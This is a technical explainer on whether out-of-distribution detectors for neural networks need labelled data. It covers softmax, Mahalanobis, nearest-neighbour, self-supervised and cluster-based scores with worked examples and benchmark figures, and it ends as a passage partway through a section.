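# Does out-of-distribution detection for neural networks need labelled validation data?

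## What out-of-distribution detection is and which labels it can use

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a neural network that are unlike its training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution, or an outlier, if it comes from a different source, such as a new object category, a faulty sensor or changed physics in a simulator. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The system can then refuse to answer or hand the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, although statisticians have studied outliers for much longer.

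Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs, and someone shows it a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this case to show what goes wrong. The classifier has two possible answers and both are false. It may also give one of them with high confidence, because of how it turns its internal numbers into probabilities. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into

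$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

These probabilities always sum to one, so the network cannot assign any probability to "neither". They depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 5 for cat and 0 for dog give a 99.3% probability of cat, and so do logits of −20 and −25. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network can give "cat" a high probability even though the picture resembles neither animal. Training on cats and dogs doesn't require the network to learn what distinguishes either of them from an airplane.

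*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that this overconfidence almost always occurs in a very common family of networks, those that compute a piecewise linear function of their input. Roughly, if you move far enough from the data in a fixed direction, the logits become linear functions of distance. The gap between the top two then generally grows with distance, and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 100%. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't go infinitely far in any direction, but the problem also occurs in practice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

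### The maximum softmax probability

The same paper introduced the simplest detector, and it uses exactly this misleading confidence. Take the largest of the softmax probabilities and treat a low value as suspicious. With the sign arranged so that a higher score means a more unusual input, the score is

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

The detector can work even though noise gets a predicted probability of 91%, because it only needs outliers to get less confident predictions than in-distribution inputs. The probability doesn't have to be an accurate measure of confidence. In the digit experiment, a random noise image got a less confident prediction than a random digit about 90% of the time.

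The score needs a classifier trained on images that are all labelled by category. It needs no examples of outliers, and the threshold is the only setting to choose.

This method assumes that uncertainty about *which* known class an input belongs to indicates uncertainty about *whether* it belongs to any. Li and colleagues argue that these are different quantities and that the method fails when they differ. A photograph of a cat that could pass for a dog may get 50% for each class, which gives it the highest uncertainty score a two-class detector can produce, even though it is in-distribution. The airplane has the opposite problem, because the classifier is confident about its class and the detector therefore doesn't flag it.

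### Four steps

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that runs some 40 methods under the same conditions. It defines a detector as a rule that flags an input $x$ as an outlier if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and otherwise lets it through. Building and checking such a rule takes four steps.

1. **Fit the score.** This covers whatever the developer learns from data in order to define $S$. For the maximum softmax probability it means training the classifier. Other detectors fit a description of the network's features (the numbers it computes for an input at one of its layers) and score an input by how far its features lie from those of the training data.
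2. **Tune it.** Many scores have settings, such as which layer to read. Some papers call this step calibration. Developers may choose the settings on validation outliers, which are examples known to be outliers and kept aside for the purpose, or on surrogate outliers, which are artificial stand-ins such as noise images.
3. **Set the threshold.** The developer picks $\lambda$, for instance so that 5% of a calibration set (in-distribution examples unused in training) would raise an alarm.
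4. **Measure what it catches.** The developer runs the finished detector on test inputs whose origin is known and counts.

Data can leak from one step to another, so it helps to keep the steps separate. Zhang and colleagues point out that several well-known papers chose their settings on the same test samples they used to report results, which makes the results look better than they should. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside validation outliers from categories that do not occur among the test outliers.

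### Three kinds of label

The word "label" has at least three meanings in this literature.

A *class label* is the category of an in-distribution example, such as "cat". An *in/out label* is a mark saying whether an example is in-distribution or an outlier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) writes it as a variable $y_{\text{out}}$ that equals 1 for an outlier and 0 for an inlier. An *outcome label* records whether the system's output or behaviour on an input was right. For the cat–dog classifier, the three can combine like this:

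| Input | Classifier's answer | Class label | In/out label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of a cat | cat | cat | in | right |
| Blurred photo of a cat | dog | cat | in | wrong |
| Photo of an airplane | cat | none | out | wrong |

A perfect outlier detector would accept the blurred cat, and the classifier would still get it wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treat predicting classifier errors and detecting inputs from another distribution as separate problems, though they use the same score for both.

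The blurred cat also shows that an in/out label depends on how one chooses to define the distribution. Zhang and colleagues label blurred and restyled images "in" because the right answer is still one of the known classes. Yang and colleagues agree that this is the mainstream view for image classifiers, but they describe high-risk uses, such as medical imaging, where a developer may want to reject anything that deviates from the training data. Such a developer would label a blurred scan "out".

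The labels also differ in how hard they are to get. Class labels come with an ordinary classifier's training set. A classifier's outcome labels come from comparing its answers with the class labels, but for other systems somebody has to observe what happened. For in/out labels, "in" examples are easy to get because the developer knows where the training data came from, but outliers are harder to get. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from a bank's AI research institute, explains that outliers are so varied that a representative collection is hard to assemble, so a plain classifier trained to separate known outliers from normal data works poorly in practice.

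The phrase "needs no labels" is therefore ambiguous, because a detector can do without one kind of label and still need the other. The maximum softmax probability needs no in/out labels to produce a score, but it comes from a classifier trained with class labels. The first part of the same tutorial covers detectors that model the inputs directly, for which RBC Borealis assume clean data without class labels. A developer who chooses such a detector's settings by trying them on known outliers is still using in/out labels. ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, can be added to a finished classifier without retraining, but the tutorial lists as a drawback that it requires at least some outliers to choose its settings.

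Even calling a training set "clean" involves a small amount of labelling, because it claims that every example is "in". That claim is usually easy to make. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish methods that assume an entirely normal training set from those that accept the data as collected, including any faults.

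### AUROC and the detection rate at 5% false alarms

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. It ranges from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect separation.

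For example, suppose four in-distribution inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two outliers have scores 3.5 and 5. There are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one in-distribution input and one outlier. The outlier at 5 scores higher than all four in-distribution inputs, and the outlier at 3.5 scores higher than three of them. The outlier has the higher score in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

Calculating an AUROC requires labels that assign each score to one of two groups, and what the AUROC measures depends on which labels are used. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 93% when the softmax score is used to separate wrong answers from right ones, which requires outcome labels. They report 95% when the same kind of score is used to separate photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images, which requires in/out labels.

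The AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less useful for running a detector. The *detection rate at 5% false alarms* is the share of outliers that raise an alarm when the threshold is set so that 5% of in-distribution inputs do. Random guessing gives 5%. The toy list has only four in-distribution scores, too few to set a 5% false-alarm rate, but it still illustrates the idea. A threshold just above 4 produces no false alarms and catches one of the two outliers. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches both but also flags one of the four in-distribution inputs.

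The two measures can give different impressions of the same detector. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as outliers. ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9% but detected only 49.1% of the outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. A second detector had an AUROC of 99.1% and detected about 95%. The AUROC depends on how well the scores rank outliers above in-distribution inputs at every threshold, including those far lower than a user would choose. The detection rate depends only on how many outliers score above the threshold that 5% of in-distribution inputs exceed.

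(Terminology note: papers rarely use the name "detection rate at 5% false alarms". They report TNR at 95% TPR, which is the same number, or FPR95, which is usually 100% minus it. "Usually" because FPR95 has two definitions. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), counts in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. Other papers count outliers as positive, and their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when 95% of outliers are flagged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warned in 2023 that these are different metrics under one name. The confusion persists: *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the ODIN definition and *What Information Matters?* (2026)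 the opposite one. The AUROC is immune, since swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves the order of every pair intact.)

Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, so neither gives the proportion of alarms that will be real. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution inputs produces about fifty false alarms and at most one real alarm per thousand inputs.

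### Near and far outliers

*Near* outliers, such as a new species shown to an animal classifier, closely resemble the training data, while *far* outliers, such as street numbers, hardly resemble it at all. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe the distinction in terms of similarity in meaning or appearance. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), was stricter and required near outliers to differ only in meaning.

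Near outliers are generally harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this with a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper articles. The softmax score reached an AUROC of 80% on words from tweets but only 61% on words from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the same score reached 76.0% on near outliers and 85.2% on far ones. That gap is partly a result of how they sorted the ImageNet outlier datasets into near and far, which was by how hard they were to detect. For the smaller CIFAR datasets they sorted by content, and the far outliers were not always easier to detect. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the score reached 88.0% on near outliers and 90.7% on far ones, but with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 80.3% on near outliers and 77.8% on far ones.

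The 2016 baseline still appears in comparisons because it remains competitive on near outliers. *RankOOD* (2025) lists its average AUROC on near outliers over three benchmarks as 83.9%, compared with 84.2% for a later method that measures distances between features. On far outliers, newer methods can score much higher. The best score in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K comparison was 95.7%, about ten points above the baseline.

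### Policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and its *policy* is the function that picks its actions. An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to end, such as a single game or one attempt by a robot to pick up a cup. There are no class labels, because the correct action has no category like "cat" attached to it, but an episode can still have an outcome label (whether the robot picked up the cup) and an in/out label.

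The term "distribution" also varies in meaning. Yang and colleagues define it by the set of known classes for most image classifiers. For agents that cannot transfer to other environments, such as many game-playing systems, they define it by the inputs. Under the second definition, a robot whose joints have stiffened since training is out of distribution even though its task is the same.

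## Fitting a score to pretrained features, with and without class labels

Some detectors score an input by how far its features lie from those of the training data. Fitting such a detector takes no labels marking inputs as in- or out-of-distribution, because the developer fits it on in-distribution data alone. The detector may still depend on class labels for training the network that computes the features, for describing where those features lie, for both, or for neither.

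### Class means and one shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a score that uses class labels both times. Write $f(x)$ for the features of input $x$ at the layer just before the logits, $y_i$ for the class label of training example $i$, $N_c$ for the number of examples in class $c$, and $N$ for the total. The developer first averages the features of each class:

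$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f(x_i).$$

The next quantity is the spread of the features around their own class mean, pooled over all classes into a single covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (f(x_i) - \mu_c)(f(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

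(Lee and colleagues use the negative of this number, so that higher means more normal.) The inverse covariance scales deviations relative to the spread of the training data. When the directions are uncorrelated, the formula divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance there and adds up the results, so a deviation of 2 adds more to the total in a direction where the training data barely vary than in one where they vary widely.

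The developer needs the class labels $y_i$ to know which examples to average together for each mean, and which mean to subtract from each example when computing the covariance.

One practical reason to pool the covariance is that a single class may have too few images to give an invertible matrix. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has no inverse. The pooled estimate uses all 50,000 images.

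There is also a theoretical reason, which comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, an old method of classification. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ makes up a fraction $\pi_c$ of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features $f$ is proportional to $\pi_c$ times the Gaussian density. Take the logarithm and multiply out the square:

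$$-\tfrac{1}{2} f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log \pi_c.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The rest is a linear function of the features, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant, which is how the last layer of a softmax classifier computes its logits. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance would therefore produce a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might have the same form.

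The derivation motivates the Mahalanobis score but does not prove its assumptions, because it infers the distribution of features from the class probabilities, and many other distributions give the same probabilities. Class probabilities depend only on how the classes compare at a given point, not on how common such features are overall. The softmax probability therefore omits a term that cancels in the derivation and keeps growing as an input moves away from all the classes at once. The Mahalanobis score includes this term.

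As a check, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A more direct check went the other way. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on the features of each class, and the test rejected it at the 5% level. A distance can still rank outliers usefully when the data aren't Gaussian, so this weakens the justification more than it weakens the score. With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN house numbers as outliers, the plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the softmax score, and a detection rate at 5% false alarms of 54.5%, compared with 32.5%. (The much higher figures for which the paper is known also involve layer weights and input perturbation, which are matters of tuning.)

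### Two classes in the plane

To see what the class means contribute, suppose a network has only two features and two equally common classes, centred on (0,0) and (4,0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.25.

A developer without class labels could fit one Gaussian to all the data. Its mean is (2,0). Its variance in the first direction is 5, which is the within-class variance of 1 plus 4 because each class centre lies 2 away from the overall mean. Its variance in the second direction is still 0.25.

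The outlier (2,0) lies halfway between the classes and resembles neither. Its squared distance from either class mean is $2^2/1 = 4$, but its distance from the mean of the single Gaussian is 0, so without labels it scores as perfectly typical. A second outlier, (0,2), has the same first feature as the centre of one class but is four standard deviations away in the second feature. Its squared distance is $2^2/0.25 = 16$ from the nearest class mean and $2^2/5 + 2^2/0.25 = 16.8$ from the mean of the single Gaussian, so both versions detect it.

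| Point | Top softmax probability | Distance to nearest class | Distance to single Gaussian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), a class centre | 99.97% | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2,0), between the classes | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0,2), off to the side | 99.97% | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |

The softmax column follows from the formula for the logits, which gives a gap of $4f_1 - 8$ between the two logits, where $f_1$ is the first feature. The second feature doesn't affect the gap. The softmax score is therefore highest for the point between the classes, and it is the same for (0,2) as for a class centre.

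With class labels, (2,0) scores 4 instead of 0, which changes it from the most typical point to a mildly unusual one. If the two classes are Gaussian, about 12% of in-distribution inputs score 4 or more by the class distance, and the threshold for 5% false alarms is between 5 and 6. The point (2,0) therefore still wouldn't raise an alarm.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The last column of the table is the remedy that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed. They fit both models, the one with class means and the single Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtract one distance from the other:

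$$S(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c) \;-\; (f(x) - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_0).$$

The point (2,0) again scores 4, but now only about 0.1% of in-distribution inputs score that high, so the score is much stronger evidence that the point is out-of-distribution. With the plain distance, an ordinary input can reach 4 through chance variation in the second feature, which is unrelated to the classes. The subtraction cancels that variation, making the point between the classes easier to distinguish from ordinary inputs.

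The same cancellation affects (0,2). Its relative score is −0.8, the same as a class centre's, so the relative score misses an input that the plain distance flags easily. Distance alone doesn't cause the loss, since the point (−4,0) still gets 16 − 7.2 = 8.8. The relative score ignores deviations in directions that don't separate the classes. Near outliers tend to differ from the training data in directions that do separate the classes, because they resemble it in most other ways. A far outlier, or an image from a faulty camera, may differ mainly in directions that don't.

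With hundreds of features, the part of the plain distance that the relative distance cancels can be most of the score. Ren and colleagues split the plain distance into one contribution per direction, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. In the 120 directions of largest variance, the outliers lay further out than in-distribution images. In the remaining directions the two groups did not differ on average, but these directions still contributed a large share of the total and obscured the difference in the first 120. In a simulation where the outliers differed in only one direction, the plain distance had an AUROC of 83.1% and the relative distance 100%.

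They compared the scores on near outliers in real data, using images, genomic sequences and a set of user requests sorted by intent (CLINC). ViT is an image network, BERT is a language model, and CLIP is trained on images paired with text.

| Features | In-distribution data and outliers | Plain AUROC | Relative AUROC | Softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
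| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Trained from scratch | genomic sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| CLIP, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 81.8% | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | user requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
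| BERT, fine-tuned | user requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | genomic sequences | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

The subtraction helps most with general-purpose features that haven't been adapted to the classes. After fine-tuning on class labels, the plain distance usually does as well or slightly better. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes the directions that all classes share, which leaves little to subtract. The exception is the genomic data, where the plain distance is barely better than guessing. The comparison leaves out far outliers, so it doesn't measure the loss that (0,2) illustrates.

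The genomic experiment also showed that a developer using the plain distance would need validation outliers to decide when to stop training. The plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% by the end, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off, so a developer using it can finish training without checking against outliers.

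The relative distance depends on class labels even more than the plain distance does. If all the data form one class, the two fitted Gaussians are identical and every input scores zero. A developer without class labels needs a substitute, such as the clusters described below or, for a reinforcement learning agent, the agent's actions.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

In the two-class example the single Gaussian fails because it fills the gap between the classes with imaginary data. A score that looks at the actual training points doesn't have this problem. Sun and colleagues store the features of the training images, scale each feature vector to length one, and score a new input by the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

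$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}.$$

This formula uses no class labels. In the two-class example, without the scaling, it ranks both outliers above the class centres. The density of training points at (2,0) is about a quarter of that at a class centre, so with plenty of data the neighbours there are about twice as far away. There are hardly any training points around (0,2).

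The scaling raised the detection rate by 61 percentage points in an ImageNet test. In-distribution images tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, so without scaling, their features can lie far apart while those of the outliers cluster near the origin. Users also have to choose the number of neighbours, $k$. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

They also offer a theoretical argument. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour is a standard way to estimate data density at a point. If outliers are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region, thresholding this distance is equivalent to the best possible rule computed from the estimated density. Near outliers violate that assumption because they lie close to the training data.

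Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on the same networks, trained in the ordinary way with class labels:

| Training data | Score | Average AUROC | Average detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 90.9% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | nearest neighbour | 94.6% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | softmax | 82.0% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 12.6% |
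| ImageNet-1K | nearest neighbour | 84.4% | 45.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had a higher detection rate than the nearest-neighbour score on three of the five outlier datasets, including house numbers (90.8% compared with 72.0%), but a much lower one on the other two, which contain photographs of scenes. On ImageNet-1K, the gap is large enough that fitting the score without class labels looks clearly better than fitting it with them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the thousand classes and the complexity of the data, which make it less accurate to model each class as a Gaussian. The nearest-neighbour score also had the higher detection rate on all four outlier datasets with a fine-tuned ViT. On CIFAR-100, however, the Mahalanobis score had excellent results with a fine-tuned ViT, so a developer can't assume that a score that works on one dataset will work on another with the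 same kind of network.

The detector still depends on class labels, because the networks learned their features from them. Detection also depends on how training uses the labels. When Sun and colleagues trained a second set of networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, the nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 94.6% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 90.9% on ImageNet-1K.

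### Features learned without class labels

To remove class labels altogether, the developer has to train the features on some other task. In self-supervised learning the task comes from the images themselves. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, used a contrastive task: make two altered copies of every image, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and train the network to recognise which copies belong together. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the network's unit-length outputs for two copies of the same image, the loss for $u_i$ is

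$$-\log \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_j / \tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_k / \tau}},$$

where the sum runs over all other copies in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the two copies are close to each other and far from everything else. The detector then scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the mean of *all* the training features.

This is the same single Gaussian that failed at (2,0), but here it works. Sehwag and colleagues also tried splitting the features into several clusters. At the last block of the network, where detection worked best, the AUROC fell as the number of clusters grew, and they settled on one. A plausible reason is that contrastive training pushes every image away from every other, including those of its own class, so the features are less likely to form tight groups with an empty gap between them.

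Older detectors that use only unlabelled data had done very badly on images. An autoencoder, which scores an image by how poorly the network reconstructs it, had an AUROC of 2.5% with CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as outliers. It nearly always rated the house numbers as more typical than the CIFAR-10 images. SSD reached 99.6% on the same task, and 90.6% with CIFAR-100 images as outliers.

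Sehwag and colleagues also trained the same network with class labels, for the same number of epochs, and applied the Mahalanobis distance to it. The self-supervised features did better in 15 of the 23 pairs of datasets, equally well in three and worse in five. This comparison may understate the value of class labels, because the Mahalanobis score can be a poor choice for features trained with them. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the self-supervised features had an AUROC of 69.6% and the supervised ones 55.3%, but the ordinary softmax score, which the paper lists elsewhere, reached 78.0%. A developer who has class labels would do better to use them with this simplest score than to discard them.

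The worst failure came from a network trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult outliers. The self-supervised features had an AUROC of 45.2%, worse than guessing, while the supervised ones had 75.5%. Adding one example from each class of outlier raised the self-supervised result to 89.4%, but using those examples means using in/out labels. Unlabelled images are easier to get, and they helped in another test. Adding 10,000 of them to the 5,000 training images of the STL-10 dataset raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers from 94.7% to 99.4%.

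A variant called SSD+ uses class labels to train the features with the supervised contrastive loss, but ignores the labels when fitting the score. Sehwag and colleagues found that ignoring them at this stage worked better than fitting one Gaussian per class. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 outliers, SSD+ had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 72.1%, only 2.5 points above the version without labels. A softmax classifier on top of the same features raised the AUROC to 78.3%.

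### Clusters as pseudo-classes

Another way to do without class labels is to cluster the training images and treat the cluster numbers as classes, as Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) do in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*.

Cohen and colleagues cluster the images with SCAN, which starts from contrastive features like those of SSD. It then trains a classifier to put each image confidently into the same cluster as its nearest neighbours, while keeping the clusters equal in size. Next, a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, learns to predict the cluster numbers as if they were real classes. The detector scores an input by the distance from its features to the nearest training features. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to the Mahalanobis distance because images placed in the wrong cluster distort the class covariances, although they found that the best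 score varied between datasets.

On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers, the features of a pretrained ResNet-152 had an AUROC of 86.5% before adaptation and 93.3% after training on the clusters. Both the quality of the clusters and the separation into two stages mattered. K-means, a much simpler clustering method, gave 87.3%. Running SCAN directly on the pretrained network gave only 89.3%, because the network lost part of what it had learned before. The exact number of clusters mattered less. For 30 ImageNet classes with bird photographs as outliers, the AUROC was 93.8% without adaptation, 99.1% with 10 clusters and 98.9% with 30.

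The fine-tuning again raised the problem of when to stop training. The AUROC after each of five epochs was 92.9%, 88.9%, 92.9%, 92.6% and 92.3%, and choosing the best epoch would require known outliers. Cohen and colleagues instead averaged the network's weights over the epochs, which gave the 93.3%.

With a ViT in place of the ResNet, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 96.7%. A similar method with the true class labels reaches 98.4%, less than two points higher, even though the clusters used as labels agreed with the true classes for only 88.3% of the images. The result is impressive, but it still relied on human labels, because the ViT had been pretrained on a large labelled ImageNet collection. That collection includes many pictures of animals and vehicles, though not the CIFAR images themselves. For the test on ImageNet classes, where this pretraining would clearly have leaked the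 class labels, Cohen and colleagues switched to CLIP, which learns from text. Training on the clusters improved CLIP's features on six of the seven outlier datasets, for example from 89.7% to 94.9% on photographs of pets.

The method assumes classes of about equal size and a single prominent object in each picture. Cohen and colleagues warn that it may do worse on unbalanced data and on classes that differ only in fine detail.

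The detectors so far use the class labels of the in-distribution data as follows:

| Detector | To train the features | To fit the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis on a pretrained network, no fine-tuning (Ren and colleagues) | no | yes |
| Nearest neighbour (Sun and colleagues) | yes | no |
| SSD+ (Sehwag and colleagues) | yes | no |
| Clusters as pseudo-classes (Cohen and colleagues) | no, clusters instead | no |
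| SSD (Sehwag and colleagues) | no | no |

### When class labels help most

The experiments suggest that class labels help more with near outliers than with far ones. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, derive this from a model that treats the training data as a graph, where each point is an altered copy of an image. Without labels, the strength of the link between two points is the probability that they come from the same original image. Labels add links between points whose originals belong to the same class. The features come from the main components of the matrix of links, and minimising a contrastive loss gives the same features. An outlier's features come from its similarity to the training points.

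Du and colleagues then ask how well a straight boundary through the features can separate outliers from in-distribution data. Leaving out some technical conditions, the reduction in error due to class labels is at least proportional to

$$\left[\,1 + \lVert A_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 \left(2N^2 - \lVert A_{\text{in}} \rVert^2\right)\right] \lVert q \rVert^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training points, $A_{\text{out}}$ holds the links between outliers and training points, $A_{\text{in}}$ holds the links among the training points without labels, and $q$ holds the links from each training point to the labelled classes. The bracket grows with $A_{\text{out}}$, so the guaranteed benefit is largest when the outliers resemble the training data. It also grows when the training points have few links among themselves, because the labels then add connections that the images alone don't provide. Far outliers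 have weak links to everything, and features learned without labels already separate them.

The "error" in this result is an upper bound on the error, computed once with labels and once without. A smaller bound usually goes with a smaller error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments agree with the theory. Du and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with and without class labels and fitted the straight boundary on three quarters of each outlier dataset. Class labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 85.9% to 89.0%, and on house numbers from 99.96% to 99.97%. These figures depend on in/out labels because fitting the boundary required known outliers. They measure the information in the features, and a detector without outliers may not be able to find all of it. When Du and colleagues fitted the boundary using a collection of random images instead, class labels raised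 the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, to 67.7%, but the detection rate at 5% false alarms was still only 8.9%.

### The label blindness argument

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a detector without class labels *must* fail under certain conditions. Suppose the input consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The self-supervised task depends only on $x_1$, while the classes depend only on $x_2$. In photographs of faces, $x_1$ might be the person's identity and $x_2$ the expression. A network that learns to match two copies of the same photograph can succeed by recognising the person, without encoding the expression. If the known classes are "happy" and "sad" and the outlier is an angry face, the features may not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

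The proof assumes that training compresses the input as far as the task allows. In symbols, the network chooses features $z$ to minimise

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, $y_1$ is the answer to the self-supervised task, and $\beta$ is a constant. All features that are good enough for the task carry the same information about $y_1$, so the second term is fixed, and the best features are those that contain the least information overall. Anything they retained about $x_2$ would add to the total without helping, so $I(x_2; z) = 0$. Selecting the training data by class doesn't change this, because filtering on one of two independent quantities reveals nothing about the other. The features of a new class then follow the same distribution as those of the known ones, and any score computed from them is a guess.

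In the two-class example, this amounts to a network that keeps only the second feature. Both class means are then 0, and the outlier (2,0) is also mapped to 0. Class labels no longer help at the fitting step, because the remaining feature doesn't separate the classes. The outlier (0,2) still scores 16. The theorem therefore concerns outliers that differ from the training data *only* in what defines the classes.

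Real networks satisfy its assumptions at best approximately. Exact independence is rare, and Yang and colleagues use a further inequality for features that contain a little information about the classes. This inequality limits how accurately the class can be predicted, but it limits the accuracy of outlier detection only indirectly. Perfect compression is the more doubtful assumption. Contrastive training applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, but detectors usually take their features from the layer before that network. Sun and colleagues found that this layer works better, probably because it retains more information. Even untrained features can carry some information. In a test by Sehwag and colleagues with one CIFAR-10 class as in-distribution and the other nine as outliers, a randomly initialised network had an average AUROC of 57.5%.

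Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters on datasets of facial expressions, car models and food dishes. In each dataset, they treated a random quarter of the classes as outliers and trained on the rest. They call these *adjacent* outliers, since they overlap with the training data even more than ordinary near outliers do. The table gives the AUROC for a softmax score trained with class labels and for contrastive features trained without them, scored by nearest neighbour. The last column gives the AUROC of the same label-free detector on far outliers, which are CIFAR-10 images.

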